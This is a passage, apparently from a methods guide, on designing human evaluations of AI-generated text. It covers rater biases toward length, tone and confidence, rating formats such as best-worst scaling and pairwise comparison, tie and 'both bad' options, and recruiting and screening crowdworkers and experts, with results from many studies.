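Having raters judge fluency first also prevents factual accuracy from influencing their fluency ratings. Psychologists call this kind of influence the halo effect, and Hosking and colleagues found signs of it when they included answers to the wrong question as an attention check. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. Neither kind of error depends on the question, and raters had been instructed to judge facts regardless of it.

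A two-page layout like that of Wallace and colleagues works well, as long as raters cannot go back and change their fluency scores.

Hosking and colleagues also provide evidence for asking about overall preference before the separate criteria. They had one group of raters score only overall quality and another check for a list of errors first. The second group's overall scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error on the list, so checking for errors probably changed what they paid attention to. Whether raters should read the source before giving their overall preference depends on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. Readers of a news summary usually haven't read the article, but an editor choosing a summary to publish probably has.

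### Length

Wu and Aji tested how raters weigh length against errors. They chose 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write twelve answers to each. The answers were of six kinds, and each kind had a version of about 100 words and another of about 50. Some were correct, and others contained deliberate errors of fact or language. One answer with major factual errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. Wu and Aji edited any answers that did not fit the plan.

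In total, 377 crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Wu and Aji turned the choices into ratings using the Elo system from chess, in which everyone starts at 1,000. A 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%, counting a tie as half a win.

| Kind of answer | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
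|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammar mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

Both groups rated the longer version of every kind of answer higher. The crowdworkers even preferred long answers with several major factual errors to short correct ones. The long answers had an expected score of 58% in that comparison, compared with 31% among the experts. The experts' figures are less precise because some kinds of answer appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons.

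A preference for the longer of two correct answers need not be a mistake, since 100 words can hold more good advice than 50. Wu and Aji note that the level of detail was one of the scoring criteria. A preference for long answers with serious errors is harder to defend. Asking the crowdworkers about accuracy separately did not help much. On that question, they rated short correct answers 963 and short answers with major errors 955.

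The effect of length varies widely between studies. On Scale AI's application, an answer won only 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than its rival, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Most summaries differ by far less than that, and in Goyal and colleagues' study length was only weakly correlated with votes (0.17 and 0.02). *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also found only a modest effect in a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which covers several languages, raters favoured longer answers most often in Hindi, where they chose the longer one as more relevant 85.6% of the time. Hosking and colleagues found that scores rose with length until repetition became a problem.

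Raters can prefer longer answers even when they are no better on the quality that matters most. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared answers to clinical questions and found that the preferred answers were longer on average but tended to score worse on safety. Researchers can look for this in their own data by counting how often the longer output wins and checking whether it also scores higher on accuracy.

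### Formatting and tone

Raters on Scale AI's application preferred answers with more formatting, such as headings and lists. They also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought, though slower models may also have written better answers. Researchers can keep loading time from influencing raters by waiting until all the texts are complete before showing any of them.

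In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, chatbot answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. These figures do not prove that a cheerful tone wins votes, since the cheerful answers may have been better in other ways.

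A warm tone can also hide differences in content. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 online posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model replied as a friend in one condition and as a therapist in another. As a friend, it agreed with the writer's view of events more often and offered a different perspective less often. Raters without clinical training found the two roles about equally helpful, and they noticed only 60% of the cases in which two clinically trained raters agreed that the model had endorsed the writer's view.

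### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of confidence more directly by changing the tone with a hidden instruction. They asked language models to summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Sometimes the instruction told the model to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and sometimes to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors and could look things up. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

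| Instruction | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. They reported errors at about a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive texts and at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious ones. Anyone who relied on the crowdworkers would have concluded that the assertive instruction made the models more accurate.

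The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers could recognise the tone of the texts they checked, and they describe their ratings as not strictly unbiased. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. This may explain their lower true error rate, but it does not explain why crowdworkers reported more errors in them than in the texts written without an instruction.

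Confident texts also got higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. It is unclear how much of this was due to tone, because good answers may sound more confident. The influence of tone on accuracy ratings is another reason to have raters check individual facts.

### Setting a length limit in the prompt

The most direct way to deal with length is to give every system the same limit, such as 100 words. This suits summaries, which often have to fit a fixed space. Researchers should check the word counts and, when a summary exceeds the limit, prompt the system again or record a failure. Cutting off the end instead would damage the summary's fluency and coverage.

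Comparing summaries written under a 100-word length limit supports the claim that one system writes better summaries of that length than another. It does not show which system people would prefer without a limit, because choosing a suitable length is part of writing well. Instructions on formatting and tone have the same drawback, though it is usually reasonable to show all news summaries as plain paragraphs.

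Changing the length of a text can also change its quality. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a model wrote answers of different intended quality for 30 tasks, and the answer intended to be better was longer in 99.3% of comparisons. The researchers then had the model rewrite answers to set word counts, so that the better answers were shorter than the worse ones. They concluded that even this could not separate a bias towards length from a preference for quality. The longer answers may have contained more useful analysis, and rewriting may have changed more than the length.

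### Comparing outputs of similar length

Another option is to leave the outputs unchanged and separately analyse the comparisons in which the overall winner's text was not longer. *SAGA* (2026), a study of language models for Nordic languages, had native speakers compare texts from a newly trained model with texts from the model it was based on. In Icelandic, the new model's texts averaged 16.4 words, compared with 12.8 for the original model, and it won 78% of the judgements that were not ties. In the 19 pairs where its text was not longer, it still won 77%.

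This is good evidence that length did not explain the Icelandic result, although 19 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The method supports the claim that people prefer a system even when it does not write more, at least on the inputs that remain, but those inputs may be unusual. If a normally wordy summarizer is brief only on simple articles, the matched comparisons show little about how it handles complicated ones.

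### Adjusting statistically

Public comparison sites can't easily set a length limit, because visitors ask whatever they like. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group that ran Chatbot Arena described an adjustment that uses all the votes. The standard ranking method gives each model a strength, β, and estimates the chance that A beats B from the difference between their strengths. LMSYS added a term for style:

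P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γx)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, x is the difference in length and γ is the estimated effect of length on votes. LMSYS divides the difference in length by the combined length of both answers, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a much larger difference than 520 against 500. It then puts the result on the same scale as the other style features. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths, which estimate how the models would compare if their answers were equally long.

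Length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. For two equally strong models, one unit of length on LMSYS's scale would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer.

The adjustment moved OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The result depended on which features LMSYS included. Claude 3 Opus would have been 14th with an adjustment for length alone and 8th with one for formatting alone. Scale AI found similar shifts in 2025, when adjusting for length, formatting and loading time together moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

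The main objection to these adjustments is that extra length can make an answer better. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning problem, where explaining each step makes the answer longer and better. The formula cannot distinguish useful explanation from padding, so it may penalize a model for better answers. The effect of style also differs between tasks. In August 2025, Arena stopped adjusting its ranking of search-based answers by default after noticing that style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

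A length-adjusted ranking therefore shows which models people would prefer at equal length, assuming that length has the same effect for every system and adds nothing of value in itself. Unadjusted votes are the right evidence that people prefer one system's answers as written, because readers will get the long answers too. Researchers who adjust should publish both rankings. If the two rankings have different winners, a new round of comparisons with a length limit would show which system does better at that length.

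## Choosing the best, choosing best and worst, comparing pairs, or rating

Researchers also have to decide what kind of answer raters can give. This choice affects how long the study takes, how much researchers learn about the weaker systems, and sometimes how the systems rank.

### What each format reveals

Suppose a rater has four summaries, A, B, C and D, of the article about the bridge. In a best choice, the rater clicks on the best one. If it is B, the researchers know that the rater prefers B to the other three, but not how those three compare, so a system that always comes second gets the same result as one that always comes last.

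In best-worst scaling, the rater picks the worst output as well as the best. If the rater marks B as best and D as worst among outputs A to D, only the order of A and C is unknown. A full ranking would include that order too, but the middle outputs are often the hardest to tell apart, so the extra answer may be close to a guess.

With k outputs, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Choosing the best output settles k − 1 of them, one for each other output. In best-worst scaling, the best output beats k − 1 others and the worst loses to k − 1 others. The pair of best and worst is counted twice, so the total is 2(k − 1) − 1, or 2k − 3.

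| Outputs shown | Pairs | Settled by a best choice | Settled by best-worst scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 9 |

With three outputs, best-worst scaling gives a full ranking. With four, one answer gives five pairs, but these are weaker evidence than five separate comparisons because a rater who misreads one output can get three pairs wrong at once.

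In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees only two outputs, so each question is easy, but there are many more questions. To compare every pair of four systems on 100 articles, raters need to answer 600 questions and read 1,200 summaries, counting repeats. Best-worst scaling takes 100 questions and 400 summaries. However, separate comparisons can reveal that a rater is inconsistent, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, while a single best-worst answer can't.

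With a rating scale, the rater gives each summary its own score, often from 1 to 5. The scores rank the summaries, apart from ties. They also show how good the rater thinks each summary is, which the other formats don't.

Rating is difficult because people use numbers differently. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) lists the usual problems. Two raters with the same opinion may choose different scores, one rater may score the same item differently on another day, and many people favour one part of the scale, such as the middle. A scale with few points forces raters to round their opinions, while one with many points can overwhelm them.

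Differences in strictness do little harm if every rater scores all the systems on the same article. If a strict rater gives system A 3 and system B 2, and a lenient rater gives them 5 and 4, both rate A one point higher. But differences in strictness distort the result if the strict rater scores mostly A's summaries and the lenient one mostly B's. Lenient raters can also give both summaries the top score of 5, even when they think one is better.

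### Evidence for best-worst scaling

Kiritchenko and Mohammad credit best-worst scaling to Jordan Louviere, who developed it in 1991 from work in mathematical psychology by Anthony Marley and Duncan Luce. Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested it against a rating scale by having crowdworkers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. Twenty people rated each term from −4 to 4. For best-worst scaling, the researchers put the terms into 6,414 sets of four, and ten people picked the most positive and the most negative term in each set. Comparing every pair once would have taken more than five million questions.

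With about 64,000 answers for each method, split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with only 30% as many answers. Its advantage was much larger on awkward phrases, such as positive phrases that contain a negation ("nothing wrong"), where reliability was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. When the same people rated 180 terms twice, 37% of their scores changed.

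This comparison favors best-worst scaling because it counts every answer equally, although a best-worst answer requires reading four terms and making two choices. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which best-worst scaling took about 4.5 times as long as assigning simple labels. The extra time matters less for summaries if raters have to read all four under either format.

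Han and colleagues argue for a cheaper method, rating each text with a simple slider. They had crowdworkers judge how positive 100 product reviews were, collecting ten scores per review in each format. The slider scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the number of stars the reviewers had given, and a seven-point scale did equally well. The slider also gave similar results to a form of best-worst scaling that sorts the reviews over several rounds, at much lower cost. However, product reviews range from furious to delighted, so they are probably easier to score than four competent summaries of one article.

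### Best-worst scaling and ratings for summaries

In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) compared the two formats on news summaries. They sampled 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and 100 from XSum, a collection of online articles with one-sentence summaries. Four models of the time (BART, PEGASUS, ProphetNet and BERTSUM) summarized each article. Crowdworkers saw the article and judged how consistent each summary was with it. As in Steen and Markert's experiments, each worker judged blocks of five articles, and three workers judged each block.

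The researchers tried a five-point scale, a ten-point scale, ordinary best-worst scaling, and a weighted form of best-worst scaling. In the weighted form, raters also scored the difference between the best and worst summaries on a three-point scale, so a choice between two similar summaries counted for less.

| Format | CNN/Daily Mail: alpha | CNN/Daily Mail: split-half | XSum: alpha | XSum: split-half |
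|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Ten-point scale | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Weighted best-worst scaling | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

On the XSum articles, where the systems differed in quality, the format made little difference to split-half reliability. BERTSUM averaged 2.79 on the five-point scale, while the other three systems averaged 3.29 to 3.43. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, all four averaged between 3.86 and 4.02. Noise in individual ratings can easily hide differences this small. When 43 workers repeated some of their work a week later, their scores on the five-point scale changed by an average of 0.92.

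Tang and colleagues suspect that best-worst scaling was more reliable on the CNN and Daily Mail articles because it made raters distinguish between summaries when they could otherwise have given every one a 5. This is plausible, but raters who are forced to choose can also agree for reasons unrelated to accuracy. If two summaries are equally accurate, for example, raters may consistently pick the more fluent or the more detailed one. The ranking would then be reliable but wouldn't measure accuracy. The experiment can't rule this out because it measured reliability, not validity.

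On both sets, the ten-point scale was somewhat more reliable than the five-point scale and swapped the second- and third-place systems, although BART had the highest average each time. With only four systems, the split-half figures are rough, but the gap between 0.46 and 0.88 is a good reason to avoid a plain five-point scale when systems are close. The best format may also depend on the criterion, since Steen and Markert found ranking more reliable than rating for coherence but less reliable for repetition.

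### Scoring outputs side by side

Seeing outputs together can help even when raters don't have to choose between them. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators evaluate machine translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking anything. When choosing, they could also answer "much better" or "about the same". The same three people judged each translation in all three ways.

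When two translations contained the same error, translators often marked it in only one of them or marked it differently in each. From Chinese to English, they marked such errors consistently 27% of the time when they saw one translation at a time and 68% of the time when they saw two side by side. From English to German, consistency rose from 45% to 79%. Some of the increase may have another cause, because the translators marked the single translations in 2023 and the side-by-side ones in 2024.

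Choosing the better translation raised agreement only slightly compared with marking errors one text at a time. Alpha rose from 0.22 to 0.24 for Chinese to English and from 0.23 to 0.24 for English to German. The main advantage of choosing was its estimated cost, which was about a third lower. It also gave the same winner as both kinds of error marking for nine of the ten pairs of systems, and no clear winner for the tenth. Choosing suits a study that only needs a ranking, but it doesn't give developers a list of errors to fix.

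*RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) combines scoring with ranking. The rater sees the outputs of all the systems next to a reference text with a fixed score, such as 100. An output that seems twice as good as the reference gets 200, and one that seems half as good gets 50. The scores rank the outputs and show how large the gaps between them are, and the scale has no upper limit.

They tested the method on 100 short texts from each of three systems, with three crowdworkers per text. They measured agreement here by intraclass correlation, on which 1 is perfect. When raters judged only overall quality, agreement was 0.68 with RankME, 0.60 when raters scored outputs against the reference without ranking them, and 0.41 on an ordinary six-point scale. When raters judged overall quality, naturalness and informativeness in one task, agreement on quality was only 0.10 with RankME and 0.02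 on the six-point scale. Separating the criteria therefore raised agreement more than changing the format did.

RankME can also handle more systems than fit on a page. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a competition in which crowdworkers used it to compare 21 systems. Each worker saw five randomly chosen outputs at a time and could rank outputs as tied.

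### Four formats on the same eight texts

Popp, Keck and colleagues (2025), in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, compared four formats in a small laboratory study. Four models each wrote 20 answers to the question "Why are listening tests conducted?", based on a short passage from a research institute's internal website. The researchers selected the best and the worst answer from each model, for a total of eight texts. A different group of five people used each format. The criteria covered comprehensibility and honesty, which included correctness and completeness.

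| Format | Mean time | Order of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 26 minutes | GPT-4, Llama 2, Luminous, Mistral |
| Yes or no for each criterion | 33 minutes | GPT-4, Llama 2, Luminous, Mistral |
| Best-worst scaling | 38 minutes | GPT-4, Mistral, Llama 2, Luminous |
| Pairwise comparison | 61 minutes | GPT-4, Luminous, Llama 2, Mistral |

GPT-4 came first every time, but the order of the other models changed. Popp and colleagues write that Mistral always came last, but in the scores they report, it came second under best-worst scaling.

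GPT-4's win depended heavily on how the researchers selected the texts. GPT-4's worst answer was still a sensible paragraph about audio quality, while Luminous's was a list of the letters A to E and Mistral's repeated one phrase until it ran out of space. Any reasonable format would have shown that GPT-4 was better on average. On the rating scale, though, the best answer from each of the other three models scored higher than both of GPT-4's. With a random sample of answers, the gap between GPT-4 and the others might have been much smaller or larger.

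The order of the three models below GPT-4 is weak evidence that the format matters. They scored 2.89, 2.81 and 2.72 on the rating scale, so one person with different tastes could have changed their order. Different people used each format, and all eight texts answered the same question. The results could reflect a real effect of format or ordinary differences between small groups of raters.

The times are more informative but also need care, because pairwise raters compared all 28 pairs on ten criteria, while best-worst raters judged only two. The 38 minutes for best-worst scaling therefore understate how slow it was. Popp and colleagues recommend the rating scale as the most cost-effective format. They estimate that comparing the eight texts properly would take 13 raters with a rating scale, 153 with best-worst scaling and 187 with pairwise comparisons. The study had only five raters per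 format, too few to make these estimates dependable.

The raters' comments help explain the times. Three of the five people who compared pairs found the task tedious or exhausting, and some started skimming texts they had already seen. Two of the five who answered yes or no wanted an option such as "partly true". Those who used best-worst scaling complained less about repetition and more about how hard it was to choose.

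### Ties and multiple picks

Raters need an option to say that they see no difference. In Song and colleagues' study, translators judged two translations about equally good in 16% to 19% of cases. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that ties in Chatbot Arena votes are most common between closely matched models, where the median tie rate was 21.1%. A high tie rate is therefore evidence that two systems are similar. The paper also shows that leaving ties out makes differences between systems look larger, so researchers should report the number of ties.

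A tie button lets raters who don't want to read carefully avoid making a comparison. It can also hide a slight preference that many people share. If 55% of raters lean towards A and 45% towards B, a forced choice from enough raters will reveal the difference, but most of them might choose a tie if they could. A forced choice is more useful when even a small lead matters. When raters may see no difference at all, as with the many summaries in Steen and Markert's study that had no repetition, forcing a choice mostly adds noise.

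With three or more outputs, researchers can let raters pick more than one, as Goyal and colleagues did. The instructions should explain what picking two means. On the comparison site in *SlopBench* (2026), visitors see two texts and mark the one that reads more like careless AI writing, or mark both. They marked both in 378 of 1,587 votes, which the site counts as draws. But a visitor can find both texts sloppy and still think one is worse, and the site has no option for visitors who find neither sloppy. A tie option with a label such as "no noticeable difference" would be clearer.

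### When even the best output is bad

Even the preferred output may not be good enough to use. Suppose system A wins on 80 of 100 articles, but in 50 of those wins its summary contains a serious mistake and the other summary is worse. A's win rate is still 80%, though at least 50 of its summaries need fixing. An ordinary tie option can hide the same problem. In *AVGen-Bench* (2026), an evaluation of generated videos, raters compared speech quality in pairs but scored the written text in each video on its own, because two videos with gibberish text would have tied.

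One solution is to split the tie option in two. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), an evaluation of synthetic speech in Indian languages, offers "both good" and "both bad". Chatbot Arena has separate buttons for ties and "both are bad". *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), which analyses Arena votes, counts a tie as half a win for each model but keeps "both bad" as a separate outcome. This is sensible, since combining them would lose the distinction between a tie and two bad responses.

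Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied how people used Arena's "both are bad" button between May 2023 and August 2024. Across all votes, 17.0% were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties. In 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that were often compared in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

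The models had not become worse, so either the questions had become harder or the voters more demanding. Chen and colleagues favour the second explanation, because the rise persisted when they adjusted for the difficulty and language of the questions and when they followed the same voters over time. Neither check was perfect, since they did not have the text of the questions and identified voters by internet address. But when voters did pick a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often as before.

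Researchers can therefore compare shares of unacceptable outputs from different years only if they also include some old, unchanged outputs to show how far standards have moved. When Chen and colleagues used other models' results to correct for the drift, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19. For the same reason, a low share is hard to interpret alone. In *RSI Arena* (2026), visitors to a conference and a website compared recent models, and 129 of the 1,291 counted votes (10%) were "both are bad". These were different people with different questions, so the result doesn't show that users have become easier to satisfy.

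The other consequence is that some voters press a "both are bad" button instead of choosing a winner. As "both are bad" votes became more common on Arena, the share of votes that picked a winner fell by 1.62 percentage points a month, almost as much as the "both are bad" share rose. These votes don't show which answer the voter disliked less. It is better to ask for the preference first and then ask, "Is the summary you chose good enough to publish without changes?" This takes one more click and records both judgments. A concrete purpose such as publication also gives raters a more definite standard than "bad".

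### Which format to use

For two systems, it is usually enough to have raters compare the outputs in pairs, with a tie option, and then say whether the chosen output is acceptable. Pairs are also the best format for long outputs. With many systems, raters don't have to compare every pair on every input, as long as the pairings are balanced.

Best-worst scaling is a good default for three or four short summaries. It takes one more click than choosing only the best, and it distinguishes a mediocre system from a terrible one. If the systems are likely to be close, Tang and colleagues' question about the size of the difference is worth adding. Asking for just the best summary makes sense when only the winner matters, or when the raters are volunteers who might leave if the task were longer. Full rankings of more than four outputs are rarely worth the effort.

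Researchers need ratings when they want to claim how good a system is or compare results across different kinds of text. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts both scored paintings and compared them in pairs. The experts agreed more closely when they compared pairs, especially on subjective qualities such as artistic conception, but the comparisons gave no common scale across categories of painting. Similarly, choices between summaries can show that system A beats system B on both sports and medical news, but not whether A is better at sports than at medicine.

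A rating scale works best if raters see all the systems' outputs for an input together and the instructions describe what each score means. If nearly all the scores in a pilot study are 4 or 5, the researchers should add points to the scale or have raters choose among outputs instead. For qualities with a clear right and wrong, such as whether a summary contains an unsupported statement, answers to a yes-or-no question about each summary are easier to interpret than scores or preferences, because they give the share of summaries with an error.

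## Recruiting, testing and keeping raters

The cheapest source of raters is usually an open crowd, meaning anyone who accepts the job on a site for small paid tasks, such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A filtered crowd includes only workers on such a site who have a good record or have passed a test. Researchers can also hire freelancers, recruit subject experts such as doctors, or ask the people who will use the system. Some rely on students, colleagues or themselves.

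| Pool | Can usually judge | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open crowd | Fluency, first impressions | Misses errors of content; some careless work | Low |
| Filtered crowd | The same, with less carelessness | Raters can agree and still be wrong | Low, plus the cost of testing |
| Freelancers | General texts that need careful reading | Usually no specialist knowledge | Moderate |
| Subject experts | Accuracy and importance in their field | Scarce; tastes may differ from readers' | High |
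| Intended users | What they like and find useful | May not notice errors or harm | Varies |
| Students, colleagues, authors | Criteria that need long explanation | May guess or share the study's hopes | Often little |

### Users or experts

Measuring what readers like requires raters who resemble those readers. For example, commuters should rate a news summary written for commuters, because editors might judge it differently. Raters who check whether a summary is accurate or complete must be able to find errors and omissions, even if they would never read such a summary otherwise.

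Some qualities matter to users but are hard for them to see. In Chi and colleagues' study of emotional support, the 94 lay raters often failed to notice that the model had endorsed the writer's view. Carelessness alone does not explain this, because they recognised the role the model was playing 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and seldom reported endorsement where the trained raters saw none. The trained raters also found endorsement hard to judge. Their kappa for it was 0.40 (95% CI 0.04 to 0.64), and they agreed that it was present in only 30 cases.

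For a support chatbot, users should choose the reply they find helpful, and trained raters should describe what each reply does. The two sets of ratings should stay separate, because averaging them would hide replies that users like but clinicians distrust.

### What crowdworkers notice

In *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, Gillick and Liu (2010) used crowdworkers to repeat part of an official evaluation. In the original, systems summarized ten news articles in 100 words, and experts scored the summaries from 1 to 10 for overall quality and linguistic quality. Gillick and Liu had two crowdworkers score each summary from eight of the systems on all 44 topics, at a total cost of $55.

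One of the eight systems only copied the opening sentences of the most recent article. Its summaries read well because a journalist wrote them, but they covered none of the other nine articles. The experts ranked it first for linguistic quality but sixth overall, while the crowdworkers ranked it first for both. Across the eight systems, the correlation between average overall and linguistic quality scores was 0.95 for the crowdworkers and 0.14 for the experts. The crowdworkers also scored content separately, and the copying system came fourth, but few differences between systems on this score were statistically significant.

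The crowdworkers saw two human-written summaries of each topic instead of the articles, which may have made content harder for them to judge. They also scored only about five summaries each, so a system could do badly because it got strict raters. Differences between raters accounted for 44% of the variation in the crowd's overall scores, and differences between systems accounted for 5%. For the experts, the figures were 28% and 13%.

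Choosing crowdworkers with long experience does not guarantee useful scores. Fabbri and colleagues required at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97%, and paid about $12 an hour, yet their crowdworkers' scores were useless for comparing systems. For example, the crowdworkers rated two summaries of a story about a royal guard who slipped on a manhole cover. One was correct and well written, while the other said that the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". Experts gave the first summary 5 out of 5 for consistency with the article and the second 2, but the crowdworkers gave them 3.8 and 3.4.

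*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence of what untrained raters look at. The researchers asked 780 crowdworkers whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by a person or a machine. Crowdworkers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was OpenAI's GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, when it was the newer GPT-3. The researchers then sorted the explanations given with 150 of the GPT-3 answers. Of the reasons raters gave, 47% were about form, such as spelling and style, and 25% were about content. Some raters took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author and others as a sign of a machine.

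The 49.9% does not show that crowdworkers are unable to compare summaries, because recognising a machine's writing is different from judging its quality. The explanations are more relevant because they show that raters with little instruction tend to judge the surface of a text, where current models seldom make mistakes.

### Crowdworkers and teachers

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, compared how crowdworkers and English teachers rated the same texts. They took 200 writing prompts from Reddit, each with a story by a Reddit user and one by GPT-2, and cut the stories to at most 150 words. Three raters scored each story from 1 to 5 on several criteria, including coherence and relevance to the prompt. The crowdworkers came from English-speaking countries and had good records. Three separate groups of them scored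 the human stories on different days, so the first row of the table gives ranges.

| Raters | Coherence: human | Coherence: GPT-2 | Relevance: human | Relevance: GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, one story at a time | 3.92–4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd, both stories together | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

Crowdworkers who saw one story at a time barely distinguished GPT-2 from human writers, although GPT-2's stories often strayed from the prompt. The teachers saw a clear difference, and so did crowdworkers when they saw both stories together. The teachers' advantage may come partly from the study design. A new group of crowdworkers scored each set of stories, but the same three teachers scored all the human stories and then, a week later, all the GPT-2 stories, so they could compare the GPT-2 stories with the human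 ones.

Crowd workers were not much cheaper than teachers. Three ratings of each of 200 stories cost $144 on Mechanical Turk, $187.50 with teachers the researchers knew, and $262.50 with certified teachers hired through Upwork. The two groups of teachers reached similar results. These prices are for short texts that any good reader can judge. Thorough fact-checking costs far more. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a procedure that took 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30 for one 300-word text.

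Results from the crowd also varied from day to day. On the second day, alpha for the coherence of the human stories was −0.03, compared with 0.14 and 0.13 on the other two. That day's crowdworkers gave the human stories 3.86 for grammar, slightly less than the 3.94 that another group gave GPT-2. Researchers who collect ratings for different systems on different days could mistake this variation for a difference in quality, so every batch should contain outputs from all the systems.

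### Limits of expert raters

Experts are inconsistent too. The evaluation that Gillick and Liu repeated happened to include 226 pairs of identical summaries, and the same expert gave both copies the same overall score in only 119 of them. In most of the other pairs, the two scores differed by one point out of ten.

Karpinska and colleagues had two of their teachers meet to discuss 60 scores on which they had disagreed most. The teachers scored these stories again before the discussion, and one of them changed their earlier score in about 20% of cases. After the discussion, they agreed on 80% of the stories. A line in the instructions about slang would have settled one dispute, in which one teacher marked it down as bad grammar and the other accepted it because it suited the prompt.

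Discussion among raters is most useful before the main study, when it can improve the definitions. Discussion after the main study makes agreement look better than it was. Agreement among Fabbri and colleagues' experts rose from an alpha of 0.41 to 0.71 after a second round in which they could see each other's scores. Researchers who hold such a round should also report the first round's alpha.

Students and colleagues are often the easiest raters to recruit and train, but they may know which system the researchers built. Authors certainly know, so they should write the test questions and leave the voting to others. Research experience does not guarantee that raters will agree. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, asked three researchers from outside their project to score 40 summaries for how well they captured the important information. The highest kappa between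 two researchers was 0.27, compared with 0.55 for the best pair of crowdworkers. This comparison favors the crowdworkers, because twelve crowdworkers form 66 pairs and three researchers form only three.

### Screening a crowd

Zhang and colleagues chose those twelve crowdworkers through a long selection that started with 200 people in the United States who had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Approval rates alone are a weak filter because clients rarely reject work. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of Mechanical Turk workers have a rate of 98% or more.

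The 200 workers first read definitions and examples of six criteria and summarized the instructions in their own words. They then judged three summaries, answering yes or no for each criterion, and the researchers compared the workers' answers with their own. The last item contained a highlighted instruction to ignore the question and select particular answers. This check removed 62 people. Only 26 workers passed it and made no more than one mistake on the rest. The researchers invited these 26 to score four summaries of each of ten articles, which took about an hour, and 12 completed the task.

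The researchers then gave the 12 workers a new task, scoring how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Eight finished it, with an alpha of 0.53. Among 276 workers who had not gone through the selection, alpha was 0.08, and removing hasty workers afterwards barely changed it. A statistical filter that estimates each worker's reliability raised alpha to 0.75 at its strictest setting, but it wasted more work than selecting raters beforehand, leaving scores for only 18 of the 30 items, with an average of 1.2 workers on each.

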